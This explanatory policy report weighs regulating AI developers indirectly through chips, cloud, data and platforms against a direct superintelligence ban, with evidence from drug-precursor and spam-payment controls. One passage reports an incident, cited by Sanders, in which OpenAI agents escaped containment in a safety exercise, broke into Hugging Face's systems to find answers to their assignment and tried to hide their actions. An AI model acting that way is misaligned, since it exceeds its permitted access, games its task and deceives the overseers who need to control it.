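# Regulating AI developers indirectly, through rules on data, computing power and platforms

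## What it means to regulate AI developers indirectly

A government can regulate advanced artificial intelligence (AI) directly or indirectly. A direct prohibition is a law that forbids building or releasing AI systems that can do certain dangerous things. An indirect rule reaches the developer, the organisation that trains the AI model, through something the developer needs. For example, a government could require a cloud provider, a company that rents out computers over the internet, to find out who is renting thousands of its chips.

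Drafts of both direct and indirect regulation exist in the United States. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a 2026 bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would directly prohibit some AI systems. According to a summary from Sanders's office, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the ban would cover any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It would also cover any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A company that broke the ban would face the "corporate death penalty", and a person who broke it would face up to 20 years in prison.

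The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, proposed the cloud rule in January 2024. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would make American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers and keep records of them, like the know-your-customer rules that banks follow. Providers would also have to tell the government when a foreign customer used their servers to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an archive entry based on a March 2025 copy of the text, lists the rule as proposed, not final.

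To enforce the ban, officials have to work out what a system can do and what it could do after modification, whereas to enforce the identity check they ask the provider for its customer file. Like the ban, the reporting duty in the cloud proposal depends on what a model might be capable of. The presidential order behind the proposal told the Secretary of Commerce to turn that capability into a set of technical conditions. Other laws often use a compute threshold as the condition, meaning an amount of computing power used in training above which legal duties apply.

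### How a model is made and reaches its users

A modern AI model is a formula containing billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Before training, these numbers are close to random and the model's output is meaningless. During training, a computer feeds examples through the formula, measures how far each output is from the right answer, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. For a language model, the task is usually to predict the next word of a text. After enough repetitions, the model's abilities are stored in its parameters, which a developer can copy like any other computer file.

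Training takes data, algorithms and compute. The data are the examples, and the algorithms are the methods for laying out the formula and deciding which way to shift each number. Compute is the computing power that a developer uses to train or run a model. It is usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication. The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 3,200 years for that. Ten thousand such chips, working together without a pause, would need about four months. A developer at the frontier therefore has to buy or rent chips by the thousand.

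Developers buy so much compute because a model's performance on its training task improves predictably as compute grows, a pattern researchers describe with scaling laws. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, estimates that the compute behind leading systems grew by a factor of 350 million over thirteen years. The three inputs can partly substitute for one another. For example, a better algorithm reaches the same ability with less compute. Developers also need chips after training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment of general-purpose AI, describes significant recent gains from letting a finished model do more computation before it answers.

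A developer can offer the finished model to the public in two ways. It can keep the parameters on servers it controls and let people send requests through a website, an app or another company's software. Or it can publish the parameters, which makes the model open-weight, so anyone can download it and run it on their own machines. Most people get open-weight models from a model host, a website that stores and distributes models. The choice matters for law because a developer that runs its own model can close a user's account, but it cannot recall a file that people have already downloaded. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* says misuse is hardest to prevent and trace with open-weight models.

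Cloud providers, model hosts and app stores are intermediaries because they stand between a developer and its inputs or users. An intermediary is a gatekeeper if it can prevent misconduct by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoer.

### Seven places to put a rule

*Mapping AI Policy*, a primer from the Institute for Law and AI (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), divides this chain into seven stages, from the chip to the user. Lawmakers have passed or proposed rules for each stage.

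The supply chain starts with the companies that design and make chips. Since October 2022 the United States has required sellers to obtain a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security before exporting the most advanced chips to China. The bureau's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that the requirement depends on where the buyer is headquartered, so it also covers a Chinese company's subsidiary in a third country. Licences can also carry conditions. One set of terms for exports to China, published in the Federal Register, requires the buyer to screen its remote users and caps shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the volume that goes to American users.

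Cloud providers are the second stage, and until recently they were a gap in the chip controls. The law firm Wiley Rein recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the bureau decided in 2009, and again in 2014, that renting out computing power was not an export. A Chinese company that could not buy an American chip could therefore rent one in a data centre abroad. A new rule, in force since 19 November 2026, narrows the gap. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. "Large" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, the bureau's measure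 of what chips can do. The rule targets renting, but it still does so by controlling the movement of chips. Its stated purpose, quoted in Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), is to make it harder for these companies "to train advanced SI models", where SI stands for "super intelligence", the bureau's current term for AI.

Data suppliers, the third group, include firms that copy text and images from the web in bulk, firms that pay people to label examples, and data brokers, which collect and sell personal information. California's Delete Act is meant to let residents have the brokers delete their personal data with a single request.

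The developers are the fourth stage. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents. The state's attorney general can sue a developer that fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework for up to $1,000,000.

The fifth stage consists of deployers, the businesses that build a model into a product such as a chatbot or a hiring tool. California's AB 316 bars defendants in damages suits from arguing that they are not responsible because the AI acted on its own.

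The sixth stage consists of platforms that turn a model's output into real-world effects. *Mapping AI Policy* gives online marketplaces, gig-work sites and social networks as examples. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act requires platforms to remove intimate images published without the subject's consent, including deepfakes, once they receive notice. Model hosts and app stores also fit best here, although they distribute the model or app rather than its output.

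Finally, rules can apply to end users. Nearly every US state now prohibits sexual deepfakes of real people made without their consent and holds the person who makes or shares one legally responsible.

One company can operate at several stages. Google designs AI chips, runs a cloud business, has a vast store of video through YouTube, trains models at Google DeepMind and sells the Gemini chatbot. A rule that relies on a cloud provider to check its customers works differently when the customer is another department of the same company.

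### Which of these rules are indirect

Indirect regulation controls developers through rules on chip makers, cloud providers, data suppliers, and the hosts and stores that distribute models. SB 53 regulates developers directly, but it lets them build a system with any capability if they publish their framework, follow it and report their incidents. Many state AI laws also place duties on developers without banning what they build, and a debate over whether to ban systems or regulate suppliers can easily overlook these laws. Duties on deployers and users govern what people do with a finished model, so they affect the developer mainly through its customers or where it sells its own product.

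Indirect regulation can still be strict. In March 2026, some months before the superintelligence bill, Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the Senate. It would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI. The moratorium restricts only an input and does not mention capabilities, but it would affect every developer that needs more room for its chips, whatever the developer planned to train.

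A government can also regulate developers directly and indirectly at once. The superintelligence bill would make it US policy to prevent superintelligent systems anywhere in the world, and it lists export controls among the means. These controls can stop American companies from selling chips to foreign developers, whose engineers the US cannot easily imprison.

### Rules written for AI and rules borrowed from other fields

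Some indirect rules, such as the chip licences and the 2026 rule on remote access, are purpose-built, meaning that lawmakers wrote them to control AI. Others are borrowed. A legislature wrote them for another problem, and regulators or courts later applied them to AI developers.

Privacy law is the clearest example of existing law borrowed to regulate AI developers. Illinois passed its Biometric Information Privacy Act in 2008 to require companies to get consent before collecting data such as fingerprints and face scans. Clearview AI later built a facial recognition system from billions of photographs copied from sites such as Facebook. People in the photographs sued under the Illinois act and other states' privacy laws, and the case ended in a $50 million settlement. In cases of serious data misuse, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, has gone further and ordered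 model deletion, which requires a company to destroy the model as well as the data behind it. Copyright works in a similar way because it gives authors control over the copying of their work, and developers copy enormous numbers of books, articles and pictures to assemble training data.

The line between the two kinds is not always sharp. The 2024 cloud proposal carries out two presidential orders. The identity check comes from the order of January 2021, which concerned foreign hackers who rent American servers, commit a crime and move to new ones before anyone can identify them. The order of October 2023 added the reports on AI training. Similarly, California amended its general privacy statute to make clear that it covers personal information in the output of an AI system.

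Lawmakers writing a rule specifically for AI can choose a trigger that they think tracks the danger, such as a quantity of computing power. A rule borrowed from another area of law keeps its old trigger. Privacy law applies when consent is missing and copyright law when copying is unauthorised, and neither trigger has much to do with how dangerous the resulting model is. A developer could train a model that helps with cyberattacks on data it had every right to use, while another could train a harmless photo sorter on stolen pictures.

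Borrowed rules have the advantage of already existing, with settled definitions, agencies to enforce them and courts that know them. Curl and Rozenshtein think privacy harms may be more tractable than other AI risks for this reason. American purpose-built rules have been less durable. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The next administration announced four months later that it would not enforce the rule, and formally removed most of it in November 2026. A 2023 order that required owners of large computing clusters to report them to the government also ended after the change of president.

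Supporters of indirect rules argue that it is more feasible for a government to control advanced AI by regulating what developers depend on than by banning dangerous systems outright. Officials can find and count chips, data centres and the companies that run them, they say, whereas a dangerous capability is hard to define in a statute, and it is hard to prove that a model has one. Heim and colleagues argue that computing power is easier to govern than the other inputs to AI because governments can detect, measure and withhold it.

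## Deciding whether indirect rules are more feasible than a ban

The case for indirect rules depends on several separate claims about law, enforcement and politics. Written out as premises, the argument is:

1. Lawmakers can define the target of an indirect rule precisely.
2. Officials can observe when someone breaks the rule.
3. Officials need to supervise only a few firms.
4. Governments already have the legal powers they need.
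5. People with other motives, such as protecting privacy or the environment, will support the rule.
6. Therefore, a government can control advanced AI more easily through indirect rules than by banning dangerous systems.

The conclusion compares two policies, so each premise has to be more true of indirect rules than of a ban. The argument also needs an assumption missing from the list, that indirect rules would stop dangerous systems if everyone obeyed them, because a rule can be easy to write and enforce without protecting anyone.

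### Defining the target

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act shows how hard it is to define a dangerous system. Its main test is human-level performance across a broad range of tasks, so officials would have to decide how many tasks make a broad range and which humans to compare the system with.

The bill also covers systems that fall short of superintelligence but might be a step towards it. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the bill's definition of a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, and nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them, including for use inside their own company. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another is the ability to get around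 restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists a system's capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions.

Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that this list would outlaw the systems that leading companies already run. Its best evidence is the press release for the bill, in which the sponsors wrote that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, provides some outside evidence. It estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research and development. People could argue about whether a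 doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but the word "automate" has no such qualifier. The criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, so an engineer could not safely rely on a generous reading of the text.

The objection is correct by the sponsors' own description of current models. But it applies only to the precursor list, which Congress could narrow while keeping the ban on superintelligence itself. Casar has since spoken of a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI. That bill would still have to define the term, which the current bill uses once without a definition. Drawing these legal lines is hard because the abilities come in degrees. A model that writes code speeds up AI research a little, and almost any chatbot can produce a false sentence that misleads someone. A legislature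 has to set a threshold for each ability and find a test that shows whether a model exceeds it.

An indirect rule can avoid this by using a measurable quantity. A developer can work out before training starts whether its run will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, and a chip seller can add up the processing performance of the chips in an order. But these quantities are only proxies for risk. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) consider training compute a good rough guide to the risk of general-purpose frontier models, but not to that of some narrow systems, which can be dangerous in one field after far less training.

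Lawmakers can therefore define a compute rule precisely, although it regulates computing power rather than the danger itself. Some other indirect rules are harder to define. A law against training on hazardous data has to specify which biology papers or hacking manuals are hazardous, and that is about as hard as specifying which models are hazardous.

### Observing a breach

Sastry and colleagues give the most detailed argument that governments can enforce rules on compute. They identify four properties that make an input governable:

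- **Detectability** means that officials can find the input. The paper's example is an Amazon cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips. They sit in servers of eight, and each server draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the servers alone need about 25 megawatts before anyone adds networking or cooling. Data centres of this kind can cover several football fields and cost billions of dollars, and their owners need permits and a grid connection.
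- **Excludability** means that someone can keep others from using the input. A developer must either own chips or rent them, and whoever holds the chips can disconnect a user. Two users also cannot use the same computing power at the same time.
- **Quantifiability** means that officials can measure the input. They can count chips, and each type of chip has a known speed, memory and connection bandwidth.
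- **Supply chain concentration** means that few companies produce the input, and that new ones cannot quickly replace them.

Sastry and colleagues rate compute "high" on all four properties and data "low" or "medium". They do not rate platforms, but the same properties can apply to model hosts and app stores. The table gives their ratings for compute and data next to a rough assessment of platforms.

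| Property | Compute | Data | Model hosts and app stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High. A large cluster fills buildings and draws tens of megawatts. | Low. A dataset fits on ordinary storage and looks like any other collection of files. | High. A host or store has to be easy to find to attract users. |
| Excludable | High. Whoever holds the chips can cut off a user. | Medium. An owner can keep data private, but loses control after publishing it. | Medium. A host can remove a model, but people who downloaded it keep their copies. |
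| Quantifiable | High. Officials can count chips and calculate their performance. | Medium. Officials can measure the size of a dataset, which tells them little about its content. | Medium. A host can count models and downloads, but neither number measures danger. |
| Concentrated supply | High. Several steps in chip production depend on one or two companies. | Low. Anyone can collect text from the web. | Medium. A few sites and stores have most of the users, but a new website is cheap to set up. |

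Data rates poorly mainly because people can copy it. A company can restrict access to an unpublished dataset it owns, which is why data gets "medium" rather than "low" for excludability. After publication, anyone with the file can share it at almost no cost, and deleting the original doesn't remove the copies. Algorithms are also easy to copy, and in the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption method. Sastry and colleagues also worry that restrictions on information mostly burden domestic developers and people who obey the law, while foreign developers and criminals continue as before.

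Data also comes from many sources. A developer refused by one website can collect similar text from thousands of others, so no supplier has as much power over developers as a maker of advanced chips does. Developers can also synthesise data, for example by having an existing model write new training examples. The paper notes large investments in ways to produce training data with less human work. A rule that withholds the original data may therefore only lead developers to use substitutes. Restrictions on data are most likely to work before publication, while one owner still holds the only copies.

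The high ratings for compute also need a qualification, because officials who find a data centre do not necessarily know what runs inside it. Most data centres that host AI also do other work. To tell the two apart, the operator would have to monitor its customers and report on them, which raises privacy concerns. Some owners could hide chips underground or inside other industrial buildings, and developers could split a training run across many smaller sites if the technique for this improves. Officials can fairly easily detect a large cluster built without permission, but it is much harder to detect that someone is training a dangerous model on a permitted one. A ban on dangerous models faces the same problem.

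### Supervising a few firms

The chip industry is unusually concentrated. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. It depends on machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes these. Sastry and colleagues estimate that Nvidia designs over 90% of data-centre graphics chips, the main type used for AI. Outside China, Amazon, Microsoft and Google own most of the data centres that can train large models.

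The same paper counts only tens of organisations that develop AI at the frontier. A ban would therefore also start with a short list, so the small number of chip suppliers favours indirect rules less than it first appears to. The better argument for regulating chips is that the list of suppliers will stay short. The ultraviolet machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a new supplier cannot appear quickly. The list of capable developers, however, grows whenever a better algorithm lowers the compute needed for a given ability, or whenever someone steals or publishes a model's parameters.

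Having few suppliers helps only if those suppliers can and will stop misconduct. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, set four conditions for when the law should penalise a third party that could have prevented someone else's wrongdoing by refusing to cooperate. First, the misconduct must be serious and penalties on the wrongdoer must be unable to deter it. Second, the third party must lack sufficient reasons of its own to step in. Third, it must be able and willing to prevent the misconduct reliably, regardless of what the wrongdoer wants or who else they could turn to. Fourth, the law must be able to induce the third party to detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost.

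Cloud providers meet these conditions for only some customers. A large American developer has offices, bank accounts and managers within reach of a court, so the government can threaten it directly and gains less from enlisting its cloud provider. A gatekeeper is much more useful against a foreign group that rents chips under a false name. The provider earns money from the rental, so it has little reason to refuse it. It can stop the work by cutting off access, but only if other providers would refuse the same customer. A provider already knows who pays and how many chips they use, but it would have to spend much more and intrude much further to find out what the customer is training.

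Rules on model hosts are less reliable. A developer whose model is removed from one site can upload it to another or share the file directly, and neither requires scarce equipment.

A related test is the "least-cost avoider" principle from the economics of accident law, which puts the duty to prevent a harm on whoever can do so most cheaply. For an illegal chip shipment, that is probably the seller, who can check an address and a company register. For a model with a dangerous ability, it is often the developer, who chose the data, has the parameters and can test the model before anyone else sees it. Curl and Rozenshtein come close to this principle when they advise lawmakers to identify the harm first, and then the actor best placed to prevent it. The principle favours indirect rules only for harms that a supplier can detect more cheaply than the developer or the government can.

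Experience with gatekeepers such as accountants, banks and lawyers gives some reasons for caution. Tuch's *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* lists among the known flaws that gatekeepers may put more effort into escaping liability than into preventing wrongdoing, and that they depend on their clients for income. When several gatekeepers work on one transaction, they can also leave gaps between them. Such gaps could arise in AI, since one company may supply the chips, another the data and a third the website where the model appears, and none of them sees the whole project.

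Tuch concludes that gatekeeper liability is justified only if, combined with direct penalties, it deters wrongdoing more cost-effectively than the alternatives, and that this is difficult to prove. He still supports a lighter duty, modelled on anti-money-laundering rules, under which gatekeepers report their suspicions to a regulator. Under such a duty, a cloud provider's sales department would not have to judge whether a customer's model is dangerous.

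### Using powers that already exist

Some indirect rules can already rely on existing law. In 2026 the US government issued a regulation, without a new vote in Congress, to tighten its controls on chips bound for data centres that rent to Chinese companies. Its existing powers cover chip exports but do not clearly cover remote access to chips through the cloud. People whose photographs or books are in training data can sue under privacy and copyright laws that predate the models.

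A ban needs new legislation. In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) says the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, where lawmakers have struggled to agree on much milder rules. President Trump has also resisted calls for more oversight.

Many of the more ambitious indirect rules need Congress too. The moratorium on data centres, for example, is still only a bill. A legal limit on the size of training runs would also require a statute in most countries. Rules that rest on executive power don't need Congress, but a new president can withdraw them, as happened with the American requirement to report large computing clusters.

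Indirect rules are more feasible than a ban when they extend existing law, but such rules have gaps. US export controls can restrict a foreign developer but don't cover what an American company trains at home. Privacy law applies to American companies, but it restricts the use of data without consent, regardless of what the model can do. A government that wants to control dangerous training within its own borders will probably need a new law, whether it chooses indirect rules or a ban.

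### Relying on allies with other motives

In 2023 a campaigner proposed on an online forum that people worried about human extinction should help other groups take AI companies to court. Artists, authors and people whose personal data ended up in training sets could sue over the use of their work or data. Poorly paid data workers could use employment and whistleblowing laws, and environmental groups could use pollution rules against data centres. Product safety and false advertising laws could restrict harmful uses. Together, these cases would limit how fast companies could expand, even if most of the people suing had no interest in superintelligence. *What are ways to prevent development of dangerous AI?*, a related forum post, suggests that communities with different worldviews could act in parallel to restrict AI companies' access to data, labour and hardware, and the ways AI is used.

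The main attraction of using existing laws was speed. A new law might take years to pass and lobbyists might dilute it, whereas a company facing a lawsuit can only try to win. The model was the Sierra Club, an American environmental organisation that sued one coal plant after another over whatever violations it could find.

One reader replied that most of these laws were poorly targeted. AI companies generally pay their researchers well, so employment law would not stop them. An AI system that runs on nuclear or geothermal power is no less dangerous than one that runs on coal. Laws that compensate people after a harm are poorly suited to a system that might become dangerous suddenly, perhaps during development. The reader also warned that a lost case can set a precedent that makes the next one harder to win. Another reader expected nuisance lawsuits to alienate sympathetic employees at the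 companies.

The campaigner conceded the point about power sources but answered that AI companies also rely on a much larger number of outsourced data workers, who are underpaid. A third participant defended the coalition by arguing that an environmental group that wants to stop a coal plant would be foolish not to help local residents who are suing because the plant will spoil their view, since the lawsuit delays the project, costs it money and may end it.

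The comparison works if delay is valuable in itself or the developer has few alternatives, but it works less well when the developer can settle the grievance and carry on. A company that pays authors for their books can still train the same model on them, and a data centre that switches to clean power can still hold the same chips. The allies then leave with what they wanted, while the people worried about dangerous systems have only made training somewhat more expensive. The lawsuits may still be worthwhile, but their effect on safety depends on how expensive a settlement is.

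Some evidence suggests that such alliances can form. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders and Steve Bannon, a prominent figure on the American right, have found common cause in opposing data centres. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* describes a London march where leaders of PauseAI, a group that wants to halt frontier development, spoke about existential risk. Another speaker, the academic Rachael Kent, had won a class action against Apple over its App Store prices. Her speech hardly touched on AI, which suggests that people who marched together did not necessarily agree on what a law should do.

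An alliance with opponents of data centres looks the most useful of these, because their opposition restricts compute whatever their reasons are. The U.S. Senate moratorium bill would halt data centre construction until Congress passes a law on AI's dangers. It would also stop owners from upgrading existing data centres and restrict exports of advanced chips to countries without AI safety laws. Developers could still train on the chips already installed.

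The ban also has supporters, including an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer quoted by Cappelletti, the engineer in a personal capacity. Roll Call reports that the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that takes the risks of superintelligence seriously, praised the sponsors but asked for "a more measured approach". Rules on inputs such as data and computing power may attract a broader coalition, though its members agree on less.

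### Leicht's case for regulating inputs

In *AI Is Not A Product*, Leicht prefers input rules for a different reason. He thinks governments are wrong to regulate AI the way they regulate cars or cigarettes, by asking whether each product causes an acceptable amount of harm.

Leicht's first reason is that the harms and benefits of a general-purpose system come from the same abilities. A model that explains chemistry well to a schoolchild may also explain it well to a criminal. Regulators who look at one field at a time will see only the harm in that field, and each will ask for its own restriction. Liability law has the same problem, because a company does not escape a lawsuit by showing that it helped many other people. Leicht expects a patchwork of restrictions that holds back useful systems, then a political backlash that removes the effective protections as well.

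He also thinks that autonomous systems will break the link between an action and the person responsible for it. An AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little supervision) may work for several users at once or act on vague instructions. Strict liability makes a company pay for harm even when it took reasonable care. If nobody can predict in detail what an agent will do, strict liability may lead companies not to deploy agents at all, rather than to take more care.

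Product rules can also be too weak. Leicht's example is the debate over whether smartphones have damaged teenagers' mental health. If they have, the damage came from the spread of many phones and apps over years, and no decision about a single product would have prevented it. Product rules also miss systems that a developer uses only internally, which can still cause harm outside the company. When Sanders announced his bill, he cited an incident in which, according to Axios, more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a large model host. The agents were looking for answers to their assignment and tried to hide their actions.

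Leicht would instead regulate the organisations that build AI and the control of data, compute and models. He accepts that this would allow some scams, job losses and crimes that product rules might have prevented, and he considers this unavoidable in a major technological change. He also argues that political capital is limited, so a government that uses it on product rules may have none left for regulating inputs.

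The argument is a good reason to regulate before deployment. It is a weaker reason to regulate suppliers rather than developers, because Leicht's "inputs" include the developers themselves. He supports transparency duties for AI companies and rules that apply to companies rather than models, and both are direct regulation.

He is also not arguing mainly against a ban on superintelligence. The point that useful and harmful abilities can't be separated counts against the precursor list, since a model good enough to automate research would also have many harmless uses. But it also counts against a limit on compute, which would block AI tutoring along with AI help for criminals. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, objects to the ban because more capable AI could speed up medicine and science, raise productivity and lower prices. A compute limit strict enough to prevent the same systems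 would give up the same benefits.

### What a ban can do that input rules cannot

A ban on dangerous systems applies no matter how someone builds them. If a new algorithm lets a developer reach superintelligence with a hundredth of the expected compute, the system will fall below a compute threshold set for the old methods, but the ban will still cover it. The ban also covers systems that the threshold misses because someone stole them or trained them on chips bought before any controls began.

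A ban also gives officials authority to act once a dangerous system exists. Under the Sanders bill, a new federal department would monitor frontier systems at every stage. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, it would supervise the removal of abilities such as subverting shutdown commands, and the destruction of any superintelligence. A chip seller's licence gives no one this authority. The department would also review plans before development and approve advanced systems before public release, a power that other American bills include without a ban.

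Curl and Rozenshtein think preventive rules are most valuable when a harm would be hard or impossible to reverse. The loss of human control over AI would be such a harm. They add that preventive rules require lawmakers to predict harms and can easily be too broad, as the precursor list was.

National bans are limited because developers can move abroad or foreign competitors can continue. Casar told reporters that some people, including in the tech industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would have the new department work with the State Department towards such an agreement. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that a British bill also seeks to ban superintelligent AI. An indirect rule on chips has an advantage here because the supply chain crosses borders. The Netherlands, Taiwan and the United States each have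 a company that the world's AI developers depend on.

### Enforcing a ban with limits on compute

A government can combine a ban with input controls. *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human* by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, proposes banning superintelligence and enforcing the ban mainly by capping compute. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that is as capable as people at most kinds of mental work.) Aguirre argues that prohibitions need crisp definitions and practical checks, which are possible for computation but not for software's capabilities.

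Under the plan, China and the United States would first each have to decide that they do not want superintelligence, and then make an agreement that lets each check on the other. A standards body would define how to count the compute used to train and run a model. Developers would report these totals for any model above 10²⁵ FLOP, or above 10¹⁸ FLOP per second in operation.

Two hard limits would follow: the total computation used to produce a model's output could not exceed 10²⁷ FLOP, and no model could run faster than 10²⁰ FLOP per second. The speed limit matters because a model that runs very fast, or in very many connected copies, could do in a day what would take people years. At full speed, 100,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would reach the speed limit, and they would take about four months to reach the limit on total computation.

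To check compliance, governments would mainly need the cooperation of a handful of large companies in the chip supply chain. Many phones already contain security hardware that lets them run only approved system software. Similar features in AI chips could help with enforcement by restricting where a chip works and which other chips it can connect to, which would cap the size of a cluster. A chip could also require a new licence after a set number of operations, so that a regulator could stop a model by withholding the next licence. Sastry and colleagues also discuss compute caps and remote enforcement, but they disagree among themselves about which of these measures would be desirable.

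The Sanders bill combines the two approaches more loosely, by adding export controls to its ban, and it would catch different systems from Aguirre's cap. The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025. The cap is ten times that, so it would leave those models legal, whereas the bill's sponsors believe that current models already show traits the bill would prohibit. Keep the Future Human acknowledges that, unless the cap is quite low, it is unlikely to stop AGI powerful enough to cause serious disruption. For systems below the cap, the plan relies on safety licences and on strict liability for models that combine high capability, generality and autonomy. Applying these rules would again require judging what a model can do, although a mistake would matter less if the cap had already ruled out the most extreme systems.

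The cap would also need updating over time. As chips get faster, a fixed limit applies to smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually perhaps to a single chip, so more owners come under supervision and the objections about privacy get stronger. Better algorithms create the opposite problem, because a developer can build a dangerously capable system while staying under the limit. Regulators could lower the cap in response, but it would then cover still more hardware. Aguirre accepts that the amount of computation might one day become largely irrelevant, in which case governments would need detailed rules based on risk or capability instead.

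## What controls on inputs and intermediaries achieved in other fields

A limit on computing power gets weaker as developers learn to get the same results with less of it. Drug producers and online fraudsters have also learned to get round controls on their suppliers, and researchers have measured how quickly. The evidence covers the chemicals that go into illegal drugs, the card payments that make spam profitable, and the checks that banks run on their customers.

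### Chemicals for illegal drugs

Methamphetamine producers often make the drug from ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, which are also used in cold medicines. These are precursors, meaning chemicals that become part of the finished drug. Police cannot find every illegal laboratory, so governments require companies that sell precursors to keep records, limit sales or check buyers.

In mid-1995 American police shut down a company that was diverting chemicals to methamphetamine producers. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, compared the market in California before and after the shutdown. The price of methamphetamine tripled, and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50%, admissions for drug treatment by 35%, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest by 55%. The price returned to its old level within four months. Purity, admissions and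 arrests for methamphetamine took longer, but were close to their old levels within eighteen months. Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime.

Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray (2025) note in *Does Regulating Drug Precursors Affect Illicit Drug Markets?*, a review of 26 studies, that hospital admissions for marijuana, heroin and cocaine did not change. A general change in hospitals or policing is therefore an unlikely explanation. The price evidence is less certain. Reuter and Caulkins (2003), in *Does precursor regulation make a difference?*, an editorial about an earlier study of hospital admissions, cited a federal price series that showed no increase in 1995.

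Reuter and Caulkins also wanted to know the total benefit of such controls, not just the size of the initial drop in hospital admissions. If admissions halved at once and then recovered steadily over eighteen months, hospitals avoided about four and a half months' worth of admissions. The burdens of a permanent rule, such as paperwork for sellers and fewer medicines for patients, can continue long after the benefit has faded.

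Most precursor controls achieved less than the 1995 closure. *The impact of precursor regulations on illicit drug markets*, by Giommoni and colleagues, counts 37 interventions, mostly American, of which 14 were effective. The other 23 failed for three main reasons: they covered chemicals that producers weren't using, they targeted small operations, or suppliers switched to new sources and routes. The count gives only a rough idea of the success rate, partly because James Cunningham's team led twelve of the studies reviewed.

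A Mexican case followed a similar course to the Californian one. Mexico restricted precursors from 2005, and in 2007 the authorities closed a pharmaceutical company that was supplying the trade. Past-month methamphetamine use in the United States fell by 45% after the closure. According to the US Department of Justice, by late 2008 Mexican traffickers had adapted by smuggling the restricted chemicals along new routes, importing related chemicals that were still legal, and changing their production methods.

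Controls can also change who makes the drug. The Czech Republic restricted sales of medicines containing pseudoephedrine in 2009, when small producers supplied most of its methamphetamine. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* (Petruželka and Barták, 2020) found no clear reduction in arrests or poisonings, but found that organised crime became more involved.

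### Card payments for goods advertised in spam

Spammers make money only if people who click on their links can pay for something. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) tried to find the part of this business that would be hardest to replace. They collected nearly a billion web links from three months of spam, identified the businesses behind the online shops the links led to, and bought pills, fake luxury goods and counterfeit software from them.

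The purchases let the researchers identify each shop's bank. When a customer pays by card, the shop sends the details to its own bank, which requests the money from the customer's bank through a network such as Visa. The customer's bank receives the identification number of the shop's bank, which the customer never sees. The researchers paid with prepaid Visa cards from a company that gave them its records of these numbers. The records covered 76 purchases, and the money had gone to only 13 banks. Three banks handled payments for more than 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study.

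The first study showed where the business might be vulnerable, but nobody tried to cut off the payments on a large scale until 2011. That year, Visa tightened its rules for banks that served online pharmacies and sellers of counterfeit goods, and brand owners began to make their own test purchases. They sent the evidence to the card network, which identified the shop's bank and told it to act. A bank that did not comply risked fines and, eventually, losing its right to offer merchant accounts, which shops need to accept cards.

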